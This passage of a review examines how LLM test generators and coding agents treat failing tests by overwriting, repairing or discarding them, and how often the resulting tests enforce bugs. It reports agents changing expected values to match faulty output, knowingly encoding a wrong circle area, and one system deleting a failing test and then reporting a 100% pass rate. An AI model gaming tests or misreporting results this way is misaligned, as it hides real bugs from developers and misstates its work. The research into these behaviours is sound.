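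CoverUp also discards tests that still fail after the last prompt. It accepts or rejects all the tests in a model's answer together, so one failing test causes the others to be discarded. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger expect that evaluating each test separately would have given better coverage. If the code under test has a bug, a single correct assertion that exposes it can also cause several good tests to be rejected.

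Otterson removes tests one by one and logs each removal. The study calls the removed tests "wrong-oracle" tests, but its only evidence is that they failed on the original code. The label is probably accurate for most of them, since some of the modules came from widely used Python packages, but it would be a guess for new code. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that filtering may discard useful tests and recommends checking expected outputs against specifications or with developers.

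### What happens to a correct test

All three designs get rid of the failure in the shop's correct test for an order of 50, but they leave different suites behind.

| Design | What happens to the test for 50 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting by rule | The tool changes the expected fee from 0 to 5 | A fault-enforcing test |
| Repair by the model | The model copies the 5 from the error message | A fault-enforcing test |
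| Repair by the model | The model tests an order of 60 instead, which ships free | A weak test |
| Repair by the model | The model keeps expecting 0, and the tool eventually drops the test | No test |
| Discarding | The tool deletes the test | No test |

The model's repairs are less predictable than the rule's. If it changes the order to 60, the new test is correct but no longer tests the one amount that the function gets wrong. Loosening the assertion to accept any fee from 0 to 5 would also let the bug pass. In either case, a reader of the finished suite would have no reason to suspect that the model had written a test that exposed the bug.

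Deleting the test loses the same evidence but does less damage afterwards, since no leftover assertion will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

However, the filter also deletes false failures, such as the test for an order of 49, which overwriting would have made useful. Suppose that 20 tests fail and only one fails because of a real bug. Overwriting all 20 gives up to 19 usable regression tests and at least one test that expects buggy output, while discarding them gives neither. Overwriting is the better choice if the code already works and nearly all failures come from the model's mistakes. It becomes a worse choice as models make fewer mistakes, because a larger share of the remaining failures come from real bugs.

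Discarding failing tests doesn't keep fault-enforcing tests out of the suite either, because a test passes the filter if the model copied the bug from the code on its first attempt. This is more likely with tools that prompt the model again whenever code remains untested, since each rejected test gives the model another chance to copy the bug.

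## How common is the practice?

A direct count of assertion overwriting would take the assertions that fail when a tool or agent first runs them and report how many are rewritten to match the program's output. Large studies of test generators and coding agents mostly count other things, such as what source is used to justify an oracle or whether a finished test contains an assertion at all. Of these studies, *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It analysed the records of 675 runs in which a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, wrote tests for existing software. The agent kept a faulty oracle in 75 runs (11.1%). Some of these cases involved overwritten assertions, but the paper doesn't report how many.

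### Oracles in published research

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one, and sorted them by seven sources of authority.

| Source of authority | What could support a verdict on the fee for an order of 50 | Main source (83 studies) | All labels (144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | The written shipping policy | 35 | 42 |
| Implementation-derived | What `shipping_fee` does now, or what its existing tests expect | 17 | 31 |
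| Model-parametric | The model's own idea of how free shipping usually works | 17 | 27 |
| Human-elicited | A shop manager's ruling on this order | 7 | 25 |
| Reference-differential | The fee from a separately written program | 5 | 8 |
| Regression-from-prior-version | The fee that an earlier version charged | 2 | 7 |
| Implicit-intrinsic | Only that the function returns a number without crashing | 0 | 4 |

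An overwritten assertion is implementation-derived because the tool takes the expected value from a run of the current code. The implementation is the main source in 17 of the 83 studies (20%) and a main or secondary source in at most 31 (37%). The last column has more labels than there are studies because 61 studies also have a secondary source.

Neither figure measures how often tools overwrite failing assertions. The implementation-derived group also includes models that read the source code and predict its output without running it, and models that imitate a project's existing tests. A reviewer might also reasonably classify a tool as specification-derived, with the code as a secondary source, if it wrote its first assertions from a policy and overwrote only those that failed.

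Mughal and Bilal define "hallucination" as a model asserting behaviour that the system does not exhibit, and 60 of the 83 studies discuss it. By that definition, the model's correct fee of 0 for an order of 50 is a hallucination, because the faulty function charges 5. Forty-six studies apply a remedy. The leading one is to run the oracle and discard it if it doesn't compile or if it rejects behaviour known to be correct. The second check requires a trusted version of the program. Mughal and Bilal do not list rewriting the expected value among the leading remedies.

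But the review could easily miss tools that overwrite. Mughal and Bilal excluded preprints and searched only titles, abstracts and keywords for terms such as "test oracle" and "assertion generation". They rejected 60 papers after reading the full text, 55 of them because they were about test generation but didn't centre on the oracle. A paper about coverage or mutation testing may describe its overwriting step in a single paragraph of the methods section. The 83 studies in the review don't include MuTAP, TestART, YATE or CoverUp.

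*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* covers a wider range of work, since its 178 publications include preprints and papers about complete tests. It compares 14 selected tools by technique. Ten of them run the tests while generating them, and eight of those ten also ask a model for repairs. But a repair may only add a missing import. The comparison lists MuTAP as using a model for repairs, although the model fixes only syntax errors. A rule overwrites MuTAP's expected values, and the comparison has no category for that. The review also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues in which assertion errors caused 85.5% of failed test executions. So tools that run their tests have frequent opportunities to overwrite expected values, but these figures don't show how often they do so.

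### What tools do with a failing assertion

Papers and product documentation usually explain what a tool does when a test fails. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) compared three tools then available to Python developers. GitHub Copilot's test-generation command did not run the tests it wrote. CoverAgent, now called Qodo Cover, discarded failing tests and asked the model not to write similar ones. Its developer, Qodo, likewise says that the first version checks whether new tests build and pass, and then whether they add coverage. The third tool, CoverUp, asked the model to repair failing tests.

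The table adds tools from other papers. The descriptions of CasModaTest and JSONATG come from the review of 178 publications. The table omits EvoSuite and Randoop because they have no predicted value to overwrite.

| Tool | Origin | Response to a failing assertion |
|---|---|---|
| MuTAP | Research | Overwrites the expected value |
| TestART | Research | Overwrites it by template, and may ask the model if the template fails |
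| YATE | Research | Overwrites it by rule, then asks the model if the test still fails |
| CoverUp | Research | Asks the model to repair the test, then discards it if it still fails |
| MockMill | Research | Asks the model to repair the test, up to a retry limit |
| CasModaTest | Research | Asks the model to repair the test |
| TestGen-LLM | Internal tool at Meta | Discards the test |
| Qodo Cover | Open-source tool from a company | Discards the test and steers the model away from similar ones |
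| GitHub Copilot's test command (2024) | Commercial product | Does nothing, because it never runs the test |
| JSONATG | Research | Reports a possible bug for manual review if the test fails on one JSON library but not on a comparable one |
| ReAssert | Research, before language models | Proposes a new expected value to the developer |

All three tools that overwrite by rule, without a developer's approval, come from research groups. Mathews and Nagappan left MuTAP out of their experiment because its design makes it hard to run on an arbitrary codebase, so few developers are likely to use it. The companies' tools in the table either discard failing tests or don't run them. However, this is a small selection of tools, and the number of tools with a given design is weak evidence of how many tests each one produces. The designs that use a model for repairs are the hardest to classify, since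 a repair may or may not change the expected value.

Mathews and Nagappan also examined the test suites the three tools generated from faulty code. They took 287 faulty student programs from four Python assignments and ran each finished test suite on both the faulty program and a reference solution.

| Tool | Finished suites | Suites that pass on the faulty program | Of those, suites that fail on the reference solution |
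|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 287 | 27 | 12 (44%) |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 287 | 171 (60%) |
| CoverUp | 91 | 91 | 62 (68%) |

Mathews and Nagappan emphasise a larger contrast, comparing CoverAgent's 60% and CoverUp's 68% with Copilot's 4.2% (12 of all 287 suites). That comparison favours Copilot, because a suite with both a fault-revealing test and a fault-enforcing one fails on both programs and so isn't among the 12. Comparing only the suites that pass on the faulty program narrows the gap, although Copilot has just 27 of those. Still, 194 of Copilot's suites exposed the fault by failing on the faulty program and passing on the reference solution, which the other two tools could not do.

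CoverUp's 62 suites can't be used to count cases of overwriting, because some of their wrong expected values may have come from a repair and others may have been there from the first attempt. Copilot, for example, wrote a wrong expected value on its first attempt for a function that was meant to add two numbers but also added 1. It asserted that the sum of 1 and 2 is 4. Copilot hadn't run the function, so the model must have worked out the faulty result from the code.

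The rejected attempts give a better idea of how often overwriting was possible. CoverUp rejected 400 attempts that failed on the faulty program but passed on the reference solution, and CoverAgent rejected 470. After a CoverUp rejection, the model could replace a correct expected value with the program's output, unless it had used its last attempt, but the counts don't show how often it did. Every program in the experiment was faulty by design, so chances to overwrite a correct assertion should be much rarer in code that mostly works.

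Mathews and Nagappan also tried a real bug. SymPy, a mathematics library, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 from January 2016 to May 2019. Given the faulty version, CoverUp and CoverAgent both discarded the tests that encoded this digit, although CoverUp's design allowed the model to copy the wrong Morse code into the assertion instead.

### Test code that agents publish

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five coding agents wrote for 2,807 GitHub repositories. The agents were OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. For each test file in a pull request, the researchers combined all the lines the agent had added into one patch and searched it for assertions. This gave them 86,156 patches to classify.

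In one study, 80.2% of the patches had weak checks or none. A weak check might only confirm that a result exists, that a condition is true or that the code called a mock. Another 11.3% compared values, and 5.7% combined two or more kinds of strong check. The remaining 2.8% checked for errors, types or the presence of an item.

A patch may change one line in a file that already has good assertions, so the 80.2% is not the share of test files that check almost nothing. Among new test files, which give a fairer picture, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly affects the overall figure. The data end in July 2025, and newer agents may write different tests.

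Explicit recording of output seems to be rare. Banik and colleagues classed a patch as weak if its only check compared the output with a stored snapshot. Counting these patches as strong, along with patches that only checked calls to mocks, changed the share of weak patches by less than one percentage point. Agents therefore seldom rely on snapshots alone, but this result doesn't cover patches that contain both a snapshot and an equality check, which belong to a different category.

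Counting equality assertions doesn't show how common the practice is either, because this scheme classes `assert fee == 5` as a strong check whether a model calculated the 5 from a policy or a tool copied it from a run. Banik and colleagues caution that an equality check doesn't necessarily test the right property.

The categories that include value comparisons also don't set an upper limit on overwriting, because some overwritten assertions fall into other categories. If an agent changes `assertFalse` to `assertTrue` to match the program, the result is a true-or-false check, which the study classes as weak. If the agent rewrites a test to expect an exception it has just observed, the result is an error check.

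Researchers could find some overwriting in the study's data. Banik and colleagues began with 103,976 test patches from individual commits (the saved steps within a pull request) and merged those that changed the same file in the same pull request. This means 17,820 of the original patches were further changes to a test file the agent had already touched. Researchers could search these for expected values that changed while the code under test stayed the same. The search would miss every change made before the agent's first commit, which is when the agent would probably run and repair new tests.

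### Records of agents at work

The records that Pasternak and colleagues analysed do include those earlier changes. They come from Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol on 225 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, with three runs per project. The agent could run its tests and read the results but was not allowed to edit the code under test.

One run on pyflwdir, a Python library, contains a clear case of overwriting. The agent wrote a test that expected a river-depth function to raise a `ValueError` when required inputs were missing. The function has a check meant to raise that error, but the check didn't stop the call, which failed later with a `TypeError` on subtracting missing values. The agent changed the test to expect the `TypeError`, and the final suite of 59 tests passed. If somebody repairs the check, this test will fail. Pasternak and colleagues note that the function's documentation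 lists the required inputs without naming an exception, so the best evidence for the original expectation is the check in the code.

In a run on another library, geometer, the agent noticed that the code calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Its final test still requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, not the correct 4π. Pasternak and colleagues show no earlier assertion with the correct area, so the agent may have written the wrong value from the start. If so, it knowingly wrote a test that enforces the fault, but it didn't overwrite a correct assertion to do so.

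The instructions made such outcomes more likely. The agent had to test the code "as it is" and stop once the whole suite passed, so it couldn't finish while the suite contained a test that exposed a bug. Its assertions also had to fail if the behaviour changed, as in a regression test. An agent with permission to fix the code or report a bug might behave differently.

The true share of runs with at least one overwritten assertion could be higher or lower than 11.1%. That figure also covers assertions that the agent weakened, rather than overwrote, until they no longer checked the intended property. It can miss runs in which the overwritten assertion was correct. For example, if the agent had changed the expected fee for an order of 49 from 4 to 5, the new value would have been correct, and the run would not have counted.

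The 11.1% figure is the share of runs with at least one faulty oracle, whether a run had one or fifty. In a related experiment on 240 projects, Codex wrote an average of 47 tests with 154 assertions per project, so the faulty oracles could be a very small share of all assertions. The records also cover only one agent with one model.

Another run on geometer shows how much repair work the figure leaves out. The agent ran its suite of 93 tests four times, and the number of failures fell from sixteen to three, then one, then none. Since the agent couldn't edit the library, it presumably removed the failures by changing the tests. Pasternak and colleagues use this run to illustrate the agent's failure to measure coverage, and don't say how many of the repairs replaced an expected value.

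Finished suites from other agents contain almost no failing tests either. In the experiment on 240 projects, the average share of tests that didn't pass was 0.17% for Cursor and practically zero for Claude Code and Codex. These agents had resolved almost every mismatch between their tests and the program, but the finished suites don't show how.

Pasternak and colleagues also prompted Codex not to change an expected value "solely to match observed output". On 41 projects, line coverage and mutation score each rose by about four percentage points. The prompt included several other instructions, such as measuring coverage, so the improvement can't be credited to this one. The researchers didn't report a new count of faulty oracles, so it's unclear whether Codex followed the instruction.

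### What a direct count would require

To measure overwriting, researchers would need to log each expected value before and after every repair. For each failing assertion, let *e* be the original expected value, *o* the program's output and *e′* the expected value after the repair. The log also has to record the input and any change to the code under test. If the input and code stay the same, the assertion fails because *e* ≠ *o*, and it counts as overwritten if *e′* = *o*. The overwriting rate is then

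overwriting rate = overwritten assertions / all failing assertions with an expected value.

Four possible repairs in the shop show how the log would separate overwriting from other edits.

| Order before the repair | Order after the repair | *e* | *o* | *e′* | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Overwritten |
| 49 | 49 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Overwritten |
| 50 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Changed input |
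| 50 | No test | 0 | 5 | None | Deleted |

Here the overwriting rate is two out of four, but only one of the two overwritten assertions had been correct. Overwriting destroys a correct expected value when the expected value *e* equals the correct value *c* and the observed output *o* does not. Counting these cases takes much more work than counting overwrites, because researchers have to establish *c* for each assertion from a specification or a later corrected version of the code.

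Even with a complete log, a count of copied values could be too high. After a test fails, a model might reread the policy, work out that an order of 49 costs 5 to ship, and correct its own mistake. The new expected value would match the output even though the model hadn't copied it from there. Repairs that loosen an assertion, for example to accept any fee from 0 to 5, would need a separate category because they don't replace one value with another.

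Collecting the data should be fairly easy. MuTAP already compares the expected and observed values before it overwrites the expected one, so it would only have to save both. Mathews and Nagappan modified CoverAgent to recover the tests it had rejected, and a similar change could record successive versions of a test in CoverUp. The Codex records already include the commands, test results and edits that showed how the pyflwdir assertion changed. Researchers could look for the same sequence in all 675 runs and report the result per failing assertion.

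## What happens to a bug when tests are fitted to the code that contains it?

No study has counted how often tools overwrite failing assertions, but Charoosaei and colleagues measured the effect of revising tests to pass on faulty code. They planted faults in three large Python projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code, revising each one until it passed. They then ran the finished tests on the correct code to see which ones asserted the buggy behavior.

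### Planting the faults

The experiment covers 145 pull requests that developers had already merged: 50 from SciPy, 50 from Qiskit (IBM's quantum-computing library) and 45 from pandas (a data-analysis library). In each, the project's tests left some of the changed lines untested. Charoosaei and colleagues used standard mutation rules to make faulty copies of the merged code, each with one small change to a comparison, an arithmetic operator, a logical operator, a constant or a return value. The shop's bug, a `>` where there should be a `>=`, could have come from such a rule.

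The rules produced 60,780 mutants, and the researchers removed most of them. They ran the project's own tests and dropped every mutant that made one fail, because developers would probably have noticed the fault before merging. Some of the remaining mutants behaved exactly like the original code and so contained no fault. To remove these, the researchers showed a model the original function next to the mutated one and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. They kept the mutant only if the model succeeded.

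Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote a test for each remaining fault without seeing the correct version. The test had to pass and cover the changed lines. The model had up to six turns and saw the result of running the test after each attempt. The usual kind of tool would delete a test that still failed after the sixth turn. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests, since the planted fault might be causing some of the failures.

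### How many tests enforced a fault

| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |
| All tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests, which pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones, depending on the project.

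The percentages are less certain than such large counts suggest, because many of the faults share a pull request. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests were more common than fault-revealing ones, because the interval for the former lies entirely above the interval for the latter in all three projects. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault had a test that enforced it.

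These shares would be higher in a real test suite, because an ordinary tool would delete the failing tests that are counted here. Without those tests, SciPy has 2,838 left, and 587 of them (21%) enforce a fault. The same calculation gives 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

All the other surviving tests are weak, so they pass whether or not the fault is there. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation*, a 2024 study of older models, helps explain why there are so many. Of the defects it examined that valid generated tests had missed, about 75% were missed because no test used the input that triggers the defect. In the shop, a test of an order of 60 can't expose a bug that affects only orders of exactly 50. Such a test doesn't help anyone find the bug, but it won't fail when someone fixes it.

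Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expect the code to raise an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. One example is the SciPy test that treats an error on the default call as correct. The model may have written an ordinary call, seen it crash on the faulty code and changed the test to expect the crash. It could also have predicted the exception from reading the code, and the results don't show which happened. Exceptions don't account for the whole gap, because Charoosaei and colleagues still found 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones after excluding the tests that expect exceptions.

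The model also saw the code from before the pull request, so it might have expected the old behaviour where the planted fault happened to restore it. Charoosaei and colleagues checked this by running the fault-enforcing tests on the old code. Of the tests they could compare, only 0.2% accepted behaviour that existed before the change.

### The same tests in later versions

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests. At each one, they planted the same fault again and ran the test on the code with and without it. At the end of the history, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, and they did so by accident. Five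 of the seven faults replaced the name of a required package with an empty string, and a later rewrite made the surrounding function crash on empty names.

This is good evidence that ordinary development rarely changes what a fault-enforcing test accepts. It is much weaker evidence of how long a real bug would last, because the researchers put the fault back at every step and did not simulate users complaining about wrong results or programmers trying to correct them. In real development, a user may well report the bug and a programmer may well fix it. The test will then fail on the corrected code, as the rewritten test for an order of 50 does.

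The projects' own tests could also expose the faults as developers added to them. None did at the start, because the researchers had removed every fault that those tests detected. For 36.3% of the tracked tests in SciPy, a developer's test failed on the fault at some later pull request, contradicting the generated test. This happened for only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

In a further simulation, Charoosaei and colleagues accumulated faults, adding at most one per pull request together with the test that enforced it. Some versions contained more than 20 faults. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them, and other faults in the code changed a test's result in fewer than 0.4% of runs. The developers' tests caught at least 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults, depending on the project. The true figures could be as high as 34% to 57%, because some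 tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't tell which fault was responsible. They describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test. To reach that state, a project would need to repeatedly merge a faulty change and accept a bad test for it.

### What a failing test is evidence of

Overwriting or deleting a failing test assumes that the test is wrong. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* states this assumption openly for its tool, MockMill. An early survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), instead counted a generated test that reveals a bug as a success for the technique, though it also called for ways to filter raw test results before developers see them. The counts from Charoosaei and colleagues can be used to estimate how often a failing test is wrong.

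In SciPy, 645 tests were still failing when the model ran out of turns. Every version of the code being tested contained a bug, but only 90 of the failing tests (about 14%) revealed it. The other 555 were invalid, meaning they also failed on the correct code. The share of failing tests that revealed the bug was 11% in both Qiskit and pandas.

Most code that developers test is not faulty in the relevant place, which makes a failure weaker evidence of a bug. Let *b* be the share of units that contain a bug, *r* the share of tests for buggy units that fail because of the bug, and *i* the share of all tests that would fail even on correct code. Then

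share of failing tests that are right = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + *i*).

For SciPy, *r* is 90/3,483, or 2.6%, and *i* is 555/3,483, or 15.9%. If every unit has a bug, *b* is 1 and the formula gives the 14% above. If only one unit in ten had a bug, about nine tests would fail because of a bug and 555 for other reasons, so the share would drop to about 1.6%. A developer would have to look into roughly 63 failures to find one caused by a bug.

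With numbers like these, overwriting is usually the right decision for a single failing test. It can also go wrong on an invalid test, if the test is for a buggy unit and its input triggers the bug. About 56 of the 555 invalid tests would be for buggy units. Even if all of them triggered the bug, overwriting would record faulty output in about 65 of the 564 failing tests (11%).

But a tool that overwrites every failing test also overwrites the nine that were right, because it can't distinguish them from the ones that were wrong. No test in the suite then fails because of a bug. If a tool had rewritten the failing SciPy tests in the actual experiment, fault-revealing tests would have fallen from 90 to zero, and fault-enforcing tests would have risen from 587 to at least 677.

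The estimate assumes that one failing test can stand for one unit and that overwriting the expected value can make it pass. About 5% of the invalid tests across the three projects didn't load, so changing the expected value wouldn't have made them pass. The figure of one unit in ten is only an illustration, and the right figure would differ between a mature library and newly written code. The estimate also assumes that the model would produce false failures at the same rate on correct code, which the experiment didn't test. If faulty code leads the model to make more mistakes, the rate on correct code should be lower, and a failing test would be somewhat better evidence of a bug than the estimate suggests.

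A bigger uncertainty is that all the counts come from tests the model had already revised, up to six times, turning many failing tests into passing ones. Some of those tests had presumably contained the model's own mistakes, and others may have had a correct expected value that the model replaced. Nobody knows how many there were of each, so the 14% can't be applied to tests that fail on their first run, which is when most tools decide what to do with them.

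Better models would also raise the share of failures that come from correct tests. If the false-failure rate in SciPy fell to a tenth of its value and nothing else changed, that share would be about 14%, even with a bug in only one unit in ten. A tool that overwrites every failing assertion would destroy those correct tests.

### How much comes from repair?

Charoosaei and colleagues give two reasons for the large number of fault-enforcing tests. A model that sees only faulty code may treat its behaviour as intended and write the wrong expected value from the start. Requiring tests to pass can also lead the model to change a correct expected value. Their experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and they suggest that future studies try generators that don't require tests to pass.

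There is good evidence for the first effect. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou and colleagues showed models a correct assertion and asked whether it was correct. In one condition the accompanying code was correct, and in the other it contained a planted fault. The models couldn't run anything, so no failure message could influence them. With the whole class in the prompt, they accepted these shares of the correct assertions:

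| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons before answering, had the highest accuracy on correct code and also the largest drop in accuracy. When asked to explain one rejection, a model gave -2 as the correct return value, which it had taken from the faulty code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs made little difference.

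Still, GPT-5-mini accepted nearly two thirds of the correct assertions that the faulty code contradicted. The experiment can't distinguish whether it recognised that the code was wrong or didn't work out what the code would return. Judging an assertion is also a different task from writing one, and Konstantinou and colleagues used only correct code when they asked models to write assertions.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) addressed that gap in a follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three sets of Python exercises, excluded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the program with the hardest fault to detect for each exercise. Five models then wrote tests under various conditions. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

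Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the models wrote their tests after the faulty program, in the same conversation, detection fell to about 14%. Every model did worse, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Adding the faulty program to the description in a fresh conversation had a similar effect. Tests based on both the description and the program detected only 1.9 percentage points more of the faults than tests based on the program alone.

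The models in this experiment could revise their tests only to fix compilation errors, so the whole drop in fault detection occurred without any rewriting of failing assertions. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't restore the lost detection. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest, which suggests that the models with access to the faulty program detected fewer because they wrote worse assertions.

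Huang, Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect with older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), they gave 11 models a task description and either a correct or an incorrect program. Of the tests generated with the correct program, 73.9% passed on the reference solution, compared with 47.1% of those generated with the incorrect program.

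Faulty code seems to confuse models as well as lead them to copy its bugs. When the models saw an incorrect program and no description, 34.8% of their tests passed on that program, compared with 26.3% when they saw a correct one. About 47% of the tests written from the incorrect program passed on the reference solution. Even if no test passed on both programs, these add up to less than 82%, so at least 18% of the tests passed on neither.

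Huang and colleagues also report more encouraging results for descriptions. Averaged over their three benchmarks, tests generated from the description alone detected 69% of the bugs. Adding the buggy program to the prompt reduced this to 63%, and replacing the description with the program reduced it to 42%. In the 2026 follow-up, adding the program roughly halved detection. The difference may be due to the choice of bugs. Huang and colleagues picked incorrect programs at random, while the follow-up used programs selected because few reference tests exposed their bugs. If a bug affects most inputs, even a model that copies some of the faulty behaviour is likely to write at least one correct assertion that exposes it.

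In the follow-up, seeing the faulty program reduced detection from 25% to 14%. If a tool then required every test to pass on that program, detection would fall to zero, because a test that passes on the faulty program can't detect the fault. This would happen whether the tool rewrote the failing tests or deleted them. Making the tests pass would account for 14 of the 25 percentage points lost, with the other 11 due to reading the faulty code.

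That split applies only to lost detections, so it doesn't show how many of the fault-enforcing tests in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas were wrong from the start and how many became wrong during revision. To find out, researchers would have to classify each test before and after revision, because a finished test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 50 looks the same whether the model first wrote 5 or 0.

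None of these studies isolates the repair step in this way. Mathews and Nagappan came close by recovering hundreds of rejected tests that would have exposed a fault, but they didn't trace what the model turned each one into. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study, describes individual repairs by a system in which several AI agents write and repair tests. On its fourth attempt at one repair, the system replaced a strict equality check with a weaker condition. In another suite, after several failed repairs, it removed the troublesome test and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. The study confirms that agents make such changes but gives no rate, and neither change is an overwrite in the strict sense.

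### Models that caught real bugs

Some results look much better for generated tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write tests for 29 real bugs from Python projects. The generated tests caught 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing tests caught five (17%). A test counted as catching a bug only if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

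The model had far more help than in the experiments with planted faults. For each bug, Vathana and colleagues assembled a folder with the patch that fixed it, the surrounding code and related test files. A search step picked the three documents that shared the most words with the function and added them to the prompt. A patch lists the lines a fix removes and their replacements, so a prompt that includes one shows both the faulty and the corrected behaviour. The developers' tests, in contrast, were general and not written with that bug in mind.

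Vathana and colleagues recommend generating tests at the time of a fix, and they acknowledge that the advantage disappears when the model has no information about the bug. Their 69% therefore measures how well a model can guard against the return of a known bug. This is consistent with the much lower figures for models that are given only faulty code and must detect the bug without being told about it.

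*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) poses a stronger challenge because its models were given the buggy code and no patch. The researchers took 36 real bugs from Java projects, each with a developer's test that exposed it. They deleted the test's assertions and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, a code model, to write new ones. The prompt didn't mention a bug. When given the whole buggy class, the models wrote assertions that failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one in 54% of cases, compared with 41% when given only the test prefix.

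One of the bugs was in jsoup, a library for processing web pages. A method was supposed to make an independent copy of a list of permitted HTML features, but the copy still shared data with the original. The test prefix copies a list and then adds an attribute to the original. A model has to infer that the new attribute shouldn't appear in the copy. A comment above the faulty method helps because it describes the copy as deep, meaning independent.

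So models can write correct assertions while looking at faulty code, at least if they have clues like that comment. They also started from an input that was certain to trigger the bug. The model in the SciPy, Qiskit and pandas experiment had to find such an input itself, and most of its tests were weak because it didn't find one.

The results are also weak evidence that the buggy code misled the models. Many of the assertions didn't compile, most often when the model saw only the test prefix. Dividing each success rate by the compilation rate gives a rough success rate for assertions that compiled. It was 83% with the test prefix alone, 68% with the buggy method added, and 70% with the whole buggy class. The comparison is imperfect because the assertions that compiled may have been for easier bugs in one condition than in another. But it fits the idea that seeing the class helped the models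 write Java that compiled and also made them more likely to accept the bug.

Bodicoat and colleagues ran each new assertion once and didn't ask the models to repair it. They counted a test as a success only if it failed on the code the model had been given. A tool that overwrites failing assertions would have made all of these successful tests enforce the bug.

### Planted faults and real bugs

The main results from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas are based on artificial faults, and it is unclear how well these represent programmers' mistakes. Charoosaei and colleagues inspected the fault-revealing tests by hand and found that many had caught obvious, unrealistic changes. They also kept only faults that a model could detect when it saw the correct code. For both reasons, they think the 2.4% to 4.8% rate of fault-revealing tests is probably too high for real bugs.

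Mutation also leaves everything around the fault intact. If a tool changes `>=` to `>` in a correct function, the function names, the neighbouring code and any comment about free shipping "from 50" stay the same. A programmer who misunderstood the policy might have written the comment wrongly too, leaving a model nothing to compare the code with. In their Java study of assertions, Konstantinou and colleagues found that such clues matter. When they replaced the descriptive names in developers' tests with names like "test0" and "var1", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging assertions fell by 13 to 15 points.

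Huang and colleagues avoided mutants, arguing that incorrect programs written by models are more realistic because they contain errors that models actually make. GPT-4's tests were two to four points more accurate, depending on the benchmark, for incorrect programs that resembled the correct solution than for programs that differed more. A mutant differs from the correct code by a single small change, so larger real mistakes could lead to somewhat worse tests than the ones in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

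Huang and colleagues also tested models on real bugs. On 41 tasks from public Python projects, they report that models detected 13.5% of the bugs when given the corrected code and 7.1% when given the buggy code. These figures count a task only if every test for it was correct. If one correct test is enough, the rates are 35.3% and 31.0%, a smaller difference. The researchers started with 993 tasks and dropped the rest, mainly because the models' tests were wrong whichever version they were given. The results for real bugs therefore point in the same direction as those for artificial bugs, but they are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

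The faults also depend on the tests each project already had. Existing tests caught more than half of the mutants that the researchers could run in SciPy and Qiskit, but only 16% in pandas, so the pandas experiment includes many faults that a more thorough suite would have caught before any model wrote a test. Those faults may be easier to notice, which could be why pandas had the highest share of fault-revealing tests. But pandas also had as high a share of fault-enforcing tests as SciPy, so even if its faults were easier to notice, that didn't prevent models from writing tests that enforced them.

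## Why do pass rate, coverage and mutation score not show the loss?

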